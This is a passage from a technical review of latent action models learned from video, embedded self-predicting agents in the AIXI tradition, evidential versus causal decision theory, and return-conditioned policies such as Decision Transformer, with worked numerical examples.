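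Several versions of the model were trained on all the video, but with the mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it. Each version then predicted 16 steps of unseen recordings, given the actions. The predictions were scored by PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, and SSIM, which compares their local structure. On a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them, the version trained with 10 hours of actions scored 53% on PSNR and 75% on SSIM. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, the scores were 85% and 100%.

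The controls also worked in regions without action labels. One version had action labels only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. Its training video of the Nether and the End, two regions that look very different, was unlabelled. It still reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM in those regions.

These scores measure how well the model follows actions that players took. In a separate test, people chose their own actions inside the model and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed five in the best earlier model they tried. An agent that practised only inside Dreamer 4 found diamonds in the real game in 0.7% of episodes. It was the first agent to do so without practising in the game itself.

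The design withholds the agent's goal from the world model and lets only actions directly influence its predictions. A model given the task "find a diamond" might predict that a diamond was about to appear because of the task itself. Hafner and colleagues also trained the predictions on ordinary stretches of play, not those selected for success, to keep them from becoming too optimistic.

The results support a weaker claim than the one behind LAPO. A model can learn most of how a world works from unlabelled video, but it learned what the controls were from a few hours of labelled video. Models trained on more varied video have offered narrower controls. Genie 3, a later Genie system trained on varied real video and games, offered only camera movements and one generic "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues could not compare it with Dreamer 4 on Minecraft.

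Researchers can also use action labels to train an inverse model directly, then use that model to label the remaining video. OpenAI's VPT took this approach with 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from YouTube. A newer imitation model did better than VPT after training on a selection of the 2,541 hours with true actions, though its more modern design may explain some of the difference.

### What the code records

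Nothing in the training loss refers to the agent. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out the consequences for a simplified model in which both networks are linear. They write the next observation as

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change that the agent's action causes and ε is every other change. If neither depends on the current observation, training the model is equivalent to *principal component analysis* of q + ε. This standard method finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore records the largest changes, whoever or whatever caused them.

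Suppose a camera films a robot's hand in front of a tree, and two numbers describe each image: the position of the hand and the position of a branch. Between frames the hand moves by a, with variance 1, and the branch moves independently by b, with variance 4. The code can hold only one number. A code that mixes the two movements has the form z = a cos φ + b sin φ, and the variance it fails to explain is

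5 − (cos²φ + 4 sin²φ) = 4 − 3 sin²φ

Recording only the hand (φ = 0) leaves an error of 4, while recording only the branch (φ = 90°) leaves an error of 1, the smallest possible. The best code therefore records only the branch and contains no information about the hand. If the branch's variance were ¼ instead, the best code would record only the hand.

A code with two numbers removes the error entirely, but any rotation of the two numbers works equally well, so changing the first number might move both the hand and the branch. In simulations with eight dimensions of action and eight of background movement, Zhang and colleagues found that no code size excluded the background movement when it had four times the variance of the action. Sensor noise did much less harm because it adds the same variance in every direction, which leaves the ranking of directions by variance unchanged.

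The analysis also shows a problem with expert recordings, which often contain little exploration. When the current frame already predicts the action, as a red light predicts braking, the code does not need to include it and records only the part of the behaviour that the frame does not predict. In the simulations, the codes held less information about the action as the demonstrator became more predictable, so Zhang and colleagues recommend more exploratory data.

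Even a perfect model of the changes may not show which action was taken. A boat that moves a metre downstream may have been rowed or may have drifted. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares the problem to recovering u from u² = 1, which both 1 and −1 satisfy. Different physical changes can produce the same image, and different actions can produce the same physical change if the surroundings also differ. Lachapelle (2025) knew of no study before *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* that examined when LAPO's training identifies the true actions.

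Extra assumptions can help recover actions from observation. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses recordings labeled with who was acting. Suppose two people with different habits row on the same river. If the rower's identity affects the boat's next position only through the rowing, then differences between their trips from the same starting points must come from their actions. The assumption fails if one of them usually rows when the current is strong and the video does not show the current.

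### Moving backgrounds

Nikulin and colleagues tested LAPO on four simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk. They recorded 5,000 expert episodes of each task and added *distractors*: background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. They made the distractors as strong as they could while still letting an imitator that knew every action recover most of the expert's performance, so poor results would reflect the quality of LAPO's codes.

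With distractors, LAPO did worse than an imitator trained only on the few labelled recordings. The bottleneck was partly responsible. Restricting the codes to a fixed set made them worse even on clean video, and removing this restriction helped there but made little difference with distractors. A tight bottleneck can even make the codes represent the background more than the body, if the background explains more of the change.

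Nikulin and colleagues then let the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, predicted compact features instead of pixels, added random distortions to the images and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. With these changes, a linear readout of the true action from the code became eight times as accurate, and the policies performed up to twice as well. They were still only slightly better than the imitator trained without the unlabelled video.

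The large code helped because it describes the whole change, so it must include the action somewhere. This works against the original idea, because the code also includes the background, and the policy has to learn to predict both.

Labels helped more when they entered training earlier. Nikulin and colleagues used them to train the code to predict the true action wherever a label existed, as well as to train the decoder in step 6. With labels on 2.5% of the data, this raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, and the policies reached 44% of the score of an imitator trained with every label. When the unlabelled video showed different bodies from the one being controlled, the supervised method did no better than imitating the labelled recordings alone, which is discouraging for learning robot control from videos of people.

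### Leaks and repairs

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, separate the state of the scene into s, which the agent's actions affect, and the background ξ, which changes independently of them. The forward model has to produce the next frame, including the new background ξ′. Only the next frame shows ξ′, and the forward model receives nothing from that frame except the code, so the code must carry information about ξ′. Lee and colleagues prove that in the linear model, every code that minimises the loss carries this information whenever the background varies in all directions.

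They tested for this leak in LAPA, a latent action model for robots, using pairs of videos in which two different robot bodies make the same movement. They computed a code from a current frame showing robot A and a next frame showing robot B, then gave the forward model that code and robot A's current frame. If the code held only the movement, the prediction would have shown robot A after moving, but it looked like robot B. Measured against robot A's next frame, the prediction's PSNR was 7.3 decibels lower than that of a normal reconstruction of that frame. Measured against robot B's next frame, it was only 1.9 decibels lower.

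Background changes interfere more when they happen often and when each one strongly affects the model's input. Designers cannot control how often the background changes, but they can reduce the effect of each change by replacing raw pixels with features from an image encoder that responds mostly to objects. They can also use two recordings of the same movement in different surroundings. The model infers the code from one recording and uses it to predict the other, so only changes common to both are useful.

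A third repair trains the code to predict some target y that the background hardly affects, such as the true action. Let z and z̃ be the codes for the same movement against two backgrounds, W the linear readout that predicts y, L its average squared error, and η the most that the background can change y, as a squared distance. Then on average

‖W(z − z̃)‖² ≤ 6L + 3η

The difference between the two predictions is the sum of the error in the first, the change in the target, and the error in the second. The square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares, which gives the bound. So if the readout is accurate and the target is stable, the readable part of the code must be nearly the same against both backgrounds.

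*Optical flow*, an estimate of how each point in the image moves between frames, can serve as the training target when there are no action labels. Flow does not depend on colour or texture, but a moving background also produces flow. LAOF, a flow-based method, therefore uses masks that mark the agent's pixels.

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) applies such masks directly to the reconstruction loss. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and a general-purpose segmentation model finds the agent's pixels in the rest of the video. Both networks still receive the full image, since the agent may be reaching for an object outside the mask. But the loss counts only errors on the agent's pixels, so encoding the background no longer reduces it.

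They compared the methods on two simulated benchmarks with moving backgrounds. One used the same four bodies as Nikulin and colleagues but with milder distractors, and the other used ten tasks for a robot arm.

| Method | Moving bodies: return, as share of expert's | Robot arm: success, as share of expert's |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 8% | 64% |
| Optical flow (LAOF) | 9% | 58% |
| Dividing the input into objects | 5% | 83% |
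| Masked loss, exact masks | 38% | 84% |
| Action labels during training | 57% | 78% |

With masks from the segmentation model, the return for the moving bodies was 36%, almost as high as with exact masks. LAOF probably gained little because it keeps the loss on the whole image, so encoding the background in the code still reduces the loss. Only the masked loss and the action labels beat LAPO on both benchmarks, and both depend on outside information about which changes belong to the agent.

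### Telling one's own effects from the world's

Animals face a related problem, since they need to know which of the changes they sense they caused themselves. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, describe a classic experiment on flies. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns to follow the stripes. When the fly turns by itself in a still cylinder, the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way, but it does not correct for them. If an experimenter twists the fly's head upside down, swapping the eyes, the fly begins to spin as soon as it moves. The usual explanation is that the nervous system uses a copy of the motor command, called an *efference copy*, to predict the sensations that the movement will cause, and attributes any other sensations to the outside world.

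Some researchers doubt that animals need such a copy. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares simulated agents that know their past actions with agents that must infer them from their observations. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives, learns and chooses actions by approximate Bayesian inference. An action-unaware agent keeps a list of possible action sequences and estimates how well each explains its observations so far, then evaluates which sequence is worth continuing.

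The experiments used ten agents of each kind. In a small T-shaped maze, every action-aware agent reached the goal from episode 33 onwards and every unaware agent from episode 36, apart from occasional lapses. On a grid of nine squares, both kinds reached 100% success at almost the same time and later became less reliable, with deeper dips for the unaware agents. The main difference was in the amount of computation required. With n past states and m possible action sequences, the computation needed to interpret the past grows as n for an aware agent and as n × m for an unaware one. There were 64 possible sequences in the maze and 256 on the grid, and the number of sequences multiplies with each additional step.

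These were easy conditions for inferring an action. The agents observed their exact position, nothing else moved, and each action always had the same effect in the same place. The agents also had the set of available actions. A latent action model must learn that set too, often from scenes in which much else is moving.

Wilkins and Stathis consider an agent that knows its actions but not which changes they cause. Their method compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅. In a situation x, the self-caused effect of action a on the next observation X′ is

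δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

The second term is the change that would have happened anyway. When an agent tries to step into a space, δ is one step if the space is free and zero if it is occupied. A neural network learns to predict the total change from x and a. Subtracting its prediction for ∅ from its prediction for a leaves the agent's contribution.

In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, the method correctly attributed the pull of gravity to the world. In the video game Freeway, it separated the chicken that the agent controls from the passing cars. In a third test, the agent stood on a rotating platform, and its own turn sometimes cancelled out the platform's in the image. The network still recovered the two opposite movements, although the platform's colour showed which way the platform would turn next.

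Other researchers have objected that doing nothing also has effects. Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment by definition. When a drone cuts its motors and falls, for example, they attribute the fall to gravity and hovering to the motors. The method also requires that the agent sometimes does nothing, that outside changes do not depend on its choice, and that it chooses its actions based only on what it observes.

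Knowing the actions makes the hand and the branch easy to separate. For a given action a, the hand moves by a on average, and the branch's average movement is zero. The branch's larger variance means that the agent needs more examples, but it does not change these averages. A latent action model cannot compute them because the video does not record which action the person took or when they did nothing.

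### A control or a summary of change

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes what happens in the world from what an agent can make happen, and assigns latent actions to the second. The basic training loss rewards a latent action's code only for describing what happens. Researchers still disagree about whether an agent can set such a code.

The best evidence that actions can be recovered from observation alone comes from Garrido and colleagues, who learned codes for actions from varied online video. Continuous codes of limited capacity captured the actions in these videos better than codes from a fixed set. They then trained a small controller to translate known actions into codes. Planning through this controller worked about as well as planning with models trained on real actions, so the codes must have contained a good deal of information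 about what an agent could control.

The controller matters because a planner that searches directly over codes may choose something that no agent can do. In a street scene, it could pick a code in which the traffic light turns green, even though no command produces that change. Translating real actions into codes rules this out, but the translator needs labelled examples. A code must also mean the same thing in different scenes, and *Olaf-World* identifies this consistency as the bottleneck for both control and transfer. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) still list learning control from unlabelled video among the field's open challenges in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*.

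Confounding would remain even if every action were recovered correctly. If drivers had heard the forecast, their speeds would give the same misleading evidence about ice whether inferred from video or recorded.

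## The view that an agent should predict its own actions as part of the world

Suppose that most cars on a motorway run the same navigation software, and one of them is about to take the next exit because of a reported jam ahead. Other cars that received the same report are probably about to exit too, so the side road will soon be crowded. The car's choice is therefore good evidence about the traffic, although it does not cause the other cars to turn off. A planner that treats this choice as an intervention ignores that evidence when it compares the two routes.

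Supporters of the third view conclude that a complete model of the world must include the agent and predict its actions along with everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this view in detail and points out that similar agents are common. Two AI systems may be copies of one base model, organisms share genes, and agents with similar tasks may arrive at similar strategies independently.

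Their other argument concerns agents that predict each other. If a rival chooses its moves by forecasting what the agent will do, a good model of the rival has to include that forecast, which depends on the rival's model of the agent, and so on without end. A model that covers both agents can treat the two forecasts as one problem. Meulemans and colleagues add that language models and similar systems already predict actions and observations in a single sequence, so the theory describes an idealised version of systems people are building.

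### From AIXI to agents that predict themselves

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, and no computer can run it. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it predicts, just as Alexei's actions are inputs from outside his video game.

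Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. It keeps separate beliefs about which environment it is in, updated with each observation, and about which policy it is running, updated with each action. An agent can be uncertain about its own policy because it does not work out its later choices until it reaches them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that people likewise make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

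Self-AIXI treats each action as evidence about its later actions, but not about the environment. An agent that keeps its beliefs about itself and the environment separate in this way can condition on its own actions without deluding itself. In the game with the prize and the frog, picking box 1 would change the agent's beliefs about its habits but not about where the prize is.

The *embedded Bayesian agents* of Meulemans and colleagues have a single set of beliefs about whole universes. A universe, λ, is a probabilistic rule that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent starts with a weight w(λ) for each universe it considers possible, and its overall forecast, ρ, is the weighted average of theirs. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and o the next observation, including any reward. Each round has four steps:

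1. The agent forecasts its own action: ρ(a | h) = Σ_λ w(λ | h) λ(a | h).
2. It acts, and gives more weight to universes in which that action was likely: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).
3. It forecasts the observation with the new weights: ρ(o | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) λ(o | h, a).
4. It observes, and gives more weight to universes in which that observation was likely: w(λ | h, a, o) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(o | h, a) / ρ(o | h, a).

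The forecast in step 1 is the *self-model*, and the one in step 3 is the *environment model*. Step 2 is where the agent differs from Self-AIXI. Each weight applies to a whole universe, so an action that changes the weights can change the agent's beliefs about its surroundings as well as about itself.

Whether an embedded agent acts differently from an agent with separate beliefs about policies and environments depends on its prior. Suppose each universe combines a policy π with an environment ν. If the prior weight of every universe is the product w(π) · w(ν), then knowing the policy gives no information about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with such a prior acts exactly like an agent with separate beliefs. It acts differently only if its prior links policies to environments, for example by giving extra weight to universes in which another agent runs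 the same policy.

### Two planning models from one set of beliefs

To compare actions, the agent needs an environment model that it can query for any action. It can extract one from its beliefs in two ways:

- evidential: ρ(o | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) λ(o | h, a)
- causal: ρ(o | h, do(a)) = Σ_λ w(λ | h) λ(o | h, a)

The causal version skips step 2 for the action under consideration and all earlier ones, so only observations change the weights. It leaves out λ(a | h), the same kind of factor that Ortega and colleagues delete from Bayes' rule. The two versions correspond to two philosophical theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken, while causal decision theory recommends the action that would bring about the best results.

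The standard case that divides them is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. An AI agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself, and it has conclusive proof that the other player is a copy. Neither sees the other's move before choosing. The agent's rewards are as follows:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent gives weight p to a universe in which both copies cooperate and weight 1 − p to one in which both defect. In the evidential calculation, cooperating leaves only the first universe and is worth 2, while defecting leaves only the second and is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

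In the causal calculation, the twin cooperates with probability p whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so the agent defects.

A supporter of the causal calculation can argue that the agent's move has no influence on the twin, and that defecting yields 1 more whichever move the twin makes. A supporter of the evidential calculation can answer that the agent knows the outcome worth 3 will not occur. Two evidential agents also get 2 each, while two causal agents get 1 each.

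The evidential argument does not need an exact copy. If the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above ¾.

Meulemans and colleagues plan with the evidential model for two reasons. It makes this kind of cooperation possible, and current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. The second reason is more about convenience than correctness. FuzzyBear's conditional probabilities were also easy to learn, but relying on them led it to enter a forest it should have avoided.

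### Discovering that the other player is a copy

The agents do not have to know in advance that they are twins. In another example, Meulemans and colleagues let two identical agents play the game repeatedly, with each agent caring only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other player being a copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other player's strategy being drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic strategies.

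With these payoffs, an evidential agent cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Say that α is 1/5, and that half of the pool's strategies defect in the first round, half of those defect again in the second, and half of those again in the third. Both agents start by defecting. In each of these three rounds, the other player is certain to defect if it is a copy and has an even chance of defecting if it is not, so each defection doubles the odds that it is a copy. The probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after the first round, 1/2 after the second and 2/3 after the third. The agents therefore defect for three rounds (assuming they defect when the probability is exactly 1/2) and cooperate from the fourth round on.

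With a lower α, the agents may never learn to cooperate. The pool includes strategies that defect forever, and two of these produce the same matching defections as a pair of copies that defect. If m is the pool's total weight on such strategies, the agents learn to cooperate only when α / (1 − α) is greater than m. Whether the same two agents cooperate or defect in the same game therefore depends on the prior.

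Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α on grounds of simplicity. A description of a universe with two identical agents needs to specify the agent only once, so it is roughly half as long as a description of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. A prior that favours short descriptions will therefore favour universes in which the agents are identical.

### Letting the self-model make the later choices

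AIXI compares every possible way of continuing, which requires an enormous search. An agent with a self-model can take a shortcut: try each possible next action in imagination, let the self-model choose all the actions after it, and take the one with the best predicted result. In symbols, it picks the action that maximises

Q(h, a) = E[(1 − γ) r + γ V(h, a, o)]

where r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is the expected future reward if the agent goes on to behave as its self-model predicts. The factor 1 − γ only keeps the values between 0 and 1.

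In a corridor of rooms with food in the last one, an agent's self-model at first predicts aimless wandering. When the agent happens to reach the next-to-last room, one step of planning is enough to find the food. After a few such visits, the self-model predicts that the agent will go to the food from there. One step of planning is then enough from the previous room too, because the self-model predicts the last move. The agent effectively plans one room further ahead each time its self-model learns its new behaviour. MuZero similarly trains its policy to predict the results of its own search.

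The original proof that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI had a gap. It assumed that the self-model's shortfall from optimal play is not much larger after an unusual action than after a typical one. Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody had shown this for any combination of policies and environments, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for the simplicity-based priors that AIXI-like agents use.

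In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) close the gap by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability at each step. They prove that its expected return eventually stays within a fixed margin of the best possible, where the margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. Their only other assumption is that the agent's beliefs give some weight to the true environment and to its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues reach a similar result for embedded agents, measured by the agent's own beliefs, by letting the agent plan further ahead as time passes.

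### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

An agent that predicts itself well may become certain that it will not take some action. Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program and decides by looking for proofs about what follows from each choice. One statement it might try to prove is:

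S: if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0.

In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the agent proves S. It will then take the five, which makes the first half of S true, and it will not take the ten, which makes the second half true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves S and takes the five.

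An agent that reasons with probabilities has Emmy's problem instead. If it is certain that it will take the five, ρ(o | h, ten) is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues respond by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that the agent's beliefs give every possible history a probability above zero. They note that this is easy to arrange by including one universe in which every action and observation is random.

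A little uncertainty makes the prediction well defined, but the prediction may still be wrong. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.999 to universe A, in which it takes the five and receives 5, and weight 0.001 to universe B, in which it picks at random and the ten is nearly always counterfeit. Taking the ten is impossible in A, so conditioning on it moves all the weight to B, and the ten looks nearly worthless. The agent therefore takes the five and receives 5, as it would in A, so it never learns that the ten was real, no matter how often it faces the choice.

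Treating the choice as an intervention would help if universe A also specified what the ten would have paid, because the causal calculation would then keep nearly all its weight on A. It would not help an agent whose beliefs about the environment were too pessimistic. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic behaviour, however poor, there are beliefs that make it look optimal and that the agent's experience never contradicts. This holds both for agents that predict themselves jointly with the world and for agents with separate beliefs.

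The agent can discover its mistake only if it sometimes takes the ten, which the random actions in Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI ensure. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt such exploration to agents with joint beliefs.

### A model that cannot compute its own agent

Predicting actions along with observations can also make the observations harder to learn. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses *joint AIXI* as its test case, the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its own model. Joint AIXI predicts the whole sequence of alternating actions and observations with one universal distribution, a weighted mixture over programs.

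The proof uses a very simple environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the next observation repeats it. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's model never settles on this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct series of observations, given the actions, falls to zero as the series grows. For the ordinary AIXI model, that probability always stays above a fixed positive number, because "the observation repeats the action" is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed weight from the start.

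Every hypothesis in the joint model has to account for the actions as well as the observations, so none consists of the copying rule alone, and no program can generate the troublesome sequence of actions. The model also gives some probability to programs that stop producing output. This can be corrected by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the total of these probabilities, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this correction, the probability of the correct observation approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing observations, even if an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

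The negative result is about a worst-case sequence of actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They consider adversarial actions because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses in its model. The model therefore has no hypothesis that describes the agent using it, and the usual guarantees about learning do not apply.

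Enlarging the set of hypotheses to include the agent is difficult because the agent uses the hypotheses to decide what to do. Adding its current policy to the set changes its forecasts, which may change its policy to one that is still not in the set. Self-reference can also lead to contradictions. For example, a program could receive a prediction of whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then do the opposite. It outputs 0 if the prediction is yes and 1 if the prediction is no, so the prediction is wrong either way.

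A *reflective oracle* is a theoretical device that programs can query about the output probabilities of other programs, including programs that use the same oracle. It avoids the contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. If it answers yes to the contrary program half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time. The probability of outputting 1 is then exactly ½, the borderline case in which the oracle may answer at random, so its answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

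Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and Self-AIXI itself. Meulemans and colleagues do the same for universes that contain embedded agents. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means a program can approximate their answers with increasing accuracy but can't determine how close it is. The construction shows that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, but it assumes unlimited computation. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that several independent players share one oracle, but they consider an oracle more sensible for a single agent predicting itself and its surroundings.

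### What a grain of truth contributes

Most of these results assume a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's beliefs give some weight to the universe it is actually in. Under this assumption, the agent's forecasts of its own actions and observations almost surely converge to the true probabilities. The result doesn't require anything to stay the same over time, so it covers worlds in which other agents are also learning.

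The prior weight of the true universe also limits the agent's total prediction loss. If that weight is w, the expected loss over the entire future is at most −log₂ w bits, which is about 10 bits for a weight of one in a thousand.

This bound gives a reason to let the prior link agents to each other. Suppose two players each follow one of 1,000 equally likely strategies. An agent that treats the players as independent gives each pair of strategies a weight of one in a million, so its loss is at most about 20 bits. An agent that gives half its weight to the possibility that the players are copies of each other has a bound of about 11 bits if they are copies and about 21 bits if they aren't. Meulemans and colleagues warn that these are only upper limits, and that a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller loss in any particular universe.

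The grain-of-truth assumption is stronger than it sounds for an agent that predicts itself. AIXI's true environment is the same however AIXI reasons, but an embedded agent's true universe includes its own policy, which depends on its prior and its planning method. Changing either one therefore changes the universe the agent has to learn. The assumption also doesn't require accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes, so the agent in universe A can have a grain of truth and still leave the ten-dollar bill on the table.

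### Where the two views differ

In the example of the icy road, the two views eventually agree. Suppose that half of all days are icy, and that drivers who have heard the forecast drive fast only on dry days. A car learns from their recordings and gives weight u to universes in which its speed is a coin flip, unrelated to the forecast. Conditioning on its own decision to drive fast then gives

P(dry | fast) = 1 − u/2

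If the weight u is zero, the car is certain that the road is dry and remains deluded. If u is 0.1, the car gives a dry road a probability of 95%, which is still far too high. But the first time the car drives fast on ice, it rules out every universe in which the driver knew the forecast. Then u rises to 1 and the probability of a dry road falls to 50%, the same as under an intervention.

The correlation in the recordings came from someone else's knowledge, and it disappears when the car makes the choice. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn this by ordinary conditioning if its beliefs include a driver like itself, but it may have to skid first. An agent that treats its actions as interventions has the correct answer from the start, as long as it knows which recorded actions were its own.

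An agent's choice stays correlated with its copy's choice when the agent decides, because the same process produces both. Both the causal and evidential views accept this as a prediction. A causal planner may fully expect its copy to make the same choice it does, but it holds the copy's choice fixed when comparing its own options, whereas an evidential planner lets the copy's choice vary with them. They disagree about how to use the correlation in a decision, and more data about the copy will not settle that.

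Random exploration can break the correlation even between exact copies. Suppose both copies intend to cooperate, but each picks a move at random in 10% of rounds, using its own random numbers. Each then cooperates 95% of the time. When one defects, it is because of its own random draw, so the other still cooperates 95% of the time. An evidential agent that has learned these frequencies values cooperating at 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and defecting at 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9, so it will start to defect.

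Random actions correct an agent's false beliefs about choices it would otherwise never make, as in the five-and-ten problem, but they can also undermine the belief that twins rely on to cooperate. Each twin believes that if it defected, the other would too. If the twins explored independently, they would find this belief false for random defections. Their actions would stay correlated if they shared their random numbers. An agent could also track both what it intended and what it did, since two copies can intend the same move even when they make different ones.

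The twins can also cooperate without evidential reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent with separate beliefs that considers it possible that the environment copies its moves. When it plays against its twin, the other player's move matches its own in every round. If it gave the copying hypothesis enough weight at the start, it comes to believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, so it cooperates. The belief is false, because the twin chooses at the same time, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it. Cooperation between two copies therefore doesn't show whether they are reasoning evidentially or reasoning causally with a mistaken model of the world.

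## Whether sampling the actions of a successful agent gives good decisions

A joint model, which predicts the agent's actions along with everything else, seems to offer a shortcut for planning. A planner sets each candidate action in turn and predicts the result. An agent with a joint model can instead specify the result it wants, predict which action usually comes before it, and take that action. For example, a chess program could choose White's moves by predicting the next move in a game that White goes on to win.

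The planner needs the probability of winning after each move, and the shortcut uses the probability of each move given a win. Bayes' rule relates the two:

P(move | win) ∝ P(move) × P(win | move)

The shortcut's answer therefore depends on how often the recorded players made a move as well as on how well the move works.

### Conditioning on a high score

Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, made this approach popular. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each written as a sequence that lists the total reward still to come, the state and the action at every step. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict each action from what precedes it. To use the model, a person replaces the reward still to come with a high target. The model samples an action, the agent carries it out, and the reward it receives is subtracted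 from the target before the next step.

The transformer itself may matter little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a simpler network that conditions on the return in the same way matched Decision Transformer on most standard locomotion tasks.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. If β is the behaviour policy and g the target return, the model's policy is

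π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where the probabilities on the right describe what happened when β was in control. The model takes the habits of the recorded agents and shifts them towards actions that more often preceded the target.

Sampling the actions of a successful agent works well in a deterministic world. If a sequence of actions once earned 100 points, repeating it from the same starting position will earn 100 points again. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on the best possible return gives an optimal policy when the world is deterministic after the starting state and the recordings include that return.

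### Luck mistaken for skill

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how the method fails when chance affects the outcome. In its example, a player chooses once among three actions, and the recorded players chose each a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1.

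Suppose the model has to aim for a return of 1. Among the recorded episodes that earned 1, the safe action accounts for ⅓ × 1 and the first gamble for ⅓ × ½. The model therefore plays safe two-thirds of the time and gambles one-third of the time, for an average of

1 × ⅔ + (−2.5) × ⅓ ≈ −0.17

A player who always took the safe action would earn 1. More data cannot help, because the model already predicts correctly that a third of the players who earned 1 gambled. Conditioning on the return discards every episode in which the gamble lost.

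The bias comes entirely from selecting episodes by their result. It is not self-delusion, because the recorded players had no information that the model lacks, and the gamble's random outcome came after their choice.

Changing the target reward sometimes leads to better decisions. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, to which this report adds numbers, the recorded players took a certain reward of 0.9 half the time and a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 1 the other half. A model with a target of 1 always takes the gamble and gets 0.1 on average, while a model with a target of 0.9 takes the certain reward.

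In another of their examples, no target return makes the model choose well. Action A succeeds nine times in ten and action B one time in ten, but the recorded players chose A only one time in ten. Successes with A then make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all episodes, and successes with B make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Conditioned on success, the model therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds half the time, although always picking A would succeed nine times in ten. Conditioning on failure, the only other return in the data, gives worse results.

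A little randomness does limited harm under the right conditions. Let ε be the largest chance that any step departs from a deterministic rule, α the share of episodes that reach the target from any given start, and H the number of steps, each worth at most 1. If the target falls by each reward received, the policy's average return falls short of the target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

If an episode has ten steps, one episode in ten reaches the target, and each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a surprise, the shortfall is at most 0.12 out of a possible 10. If the chance of a surprise is one in a hundred, the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10 anyway.

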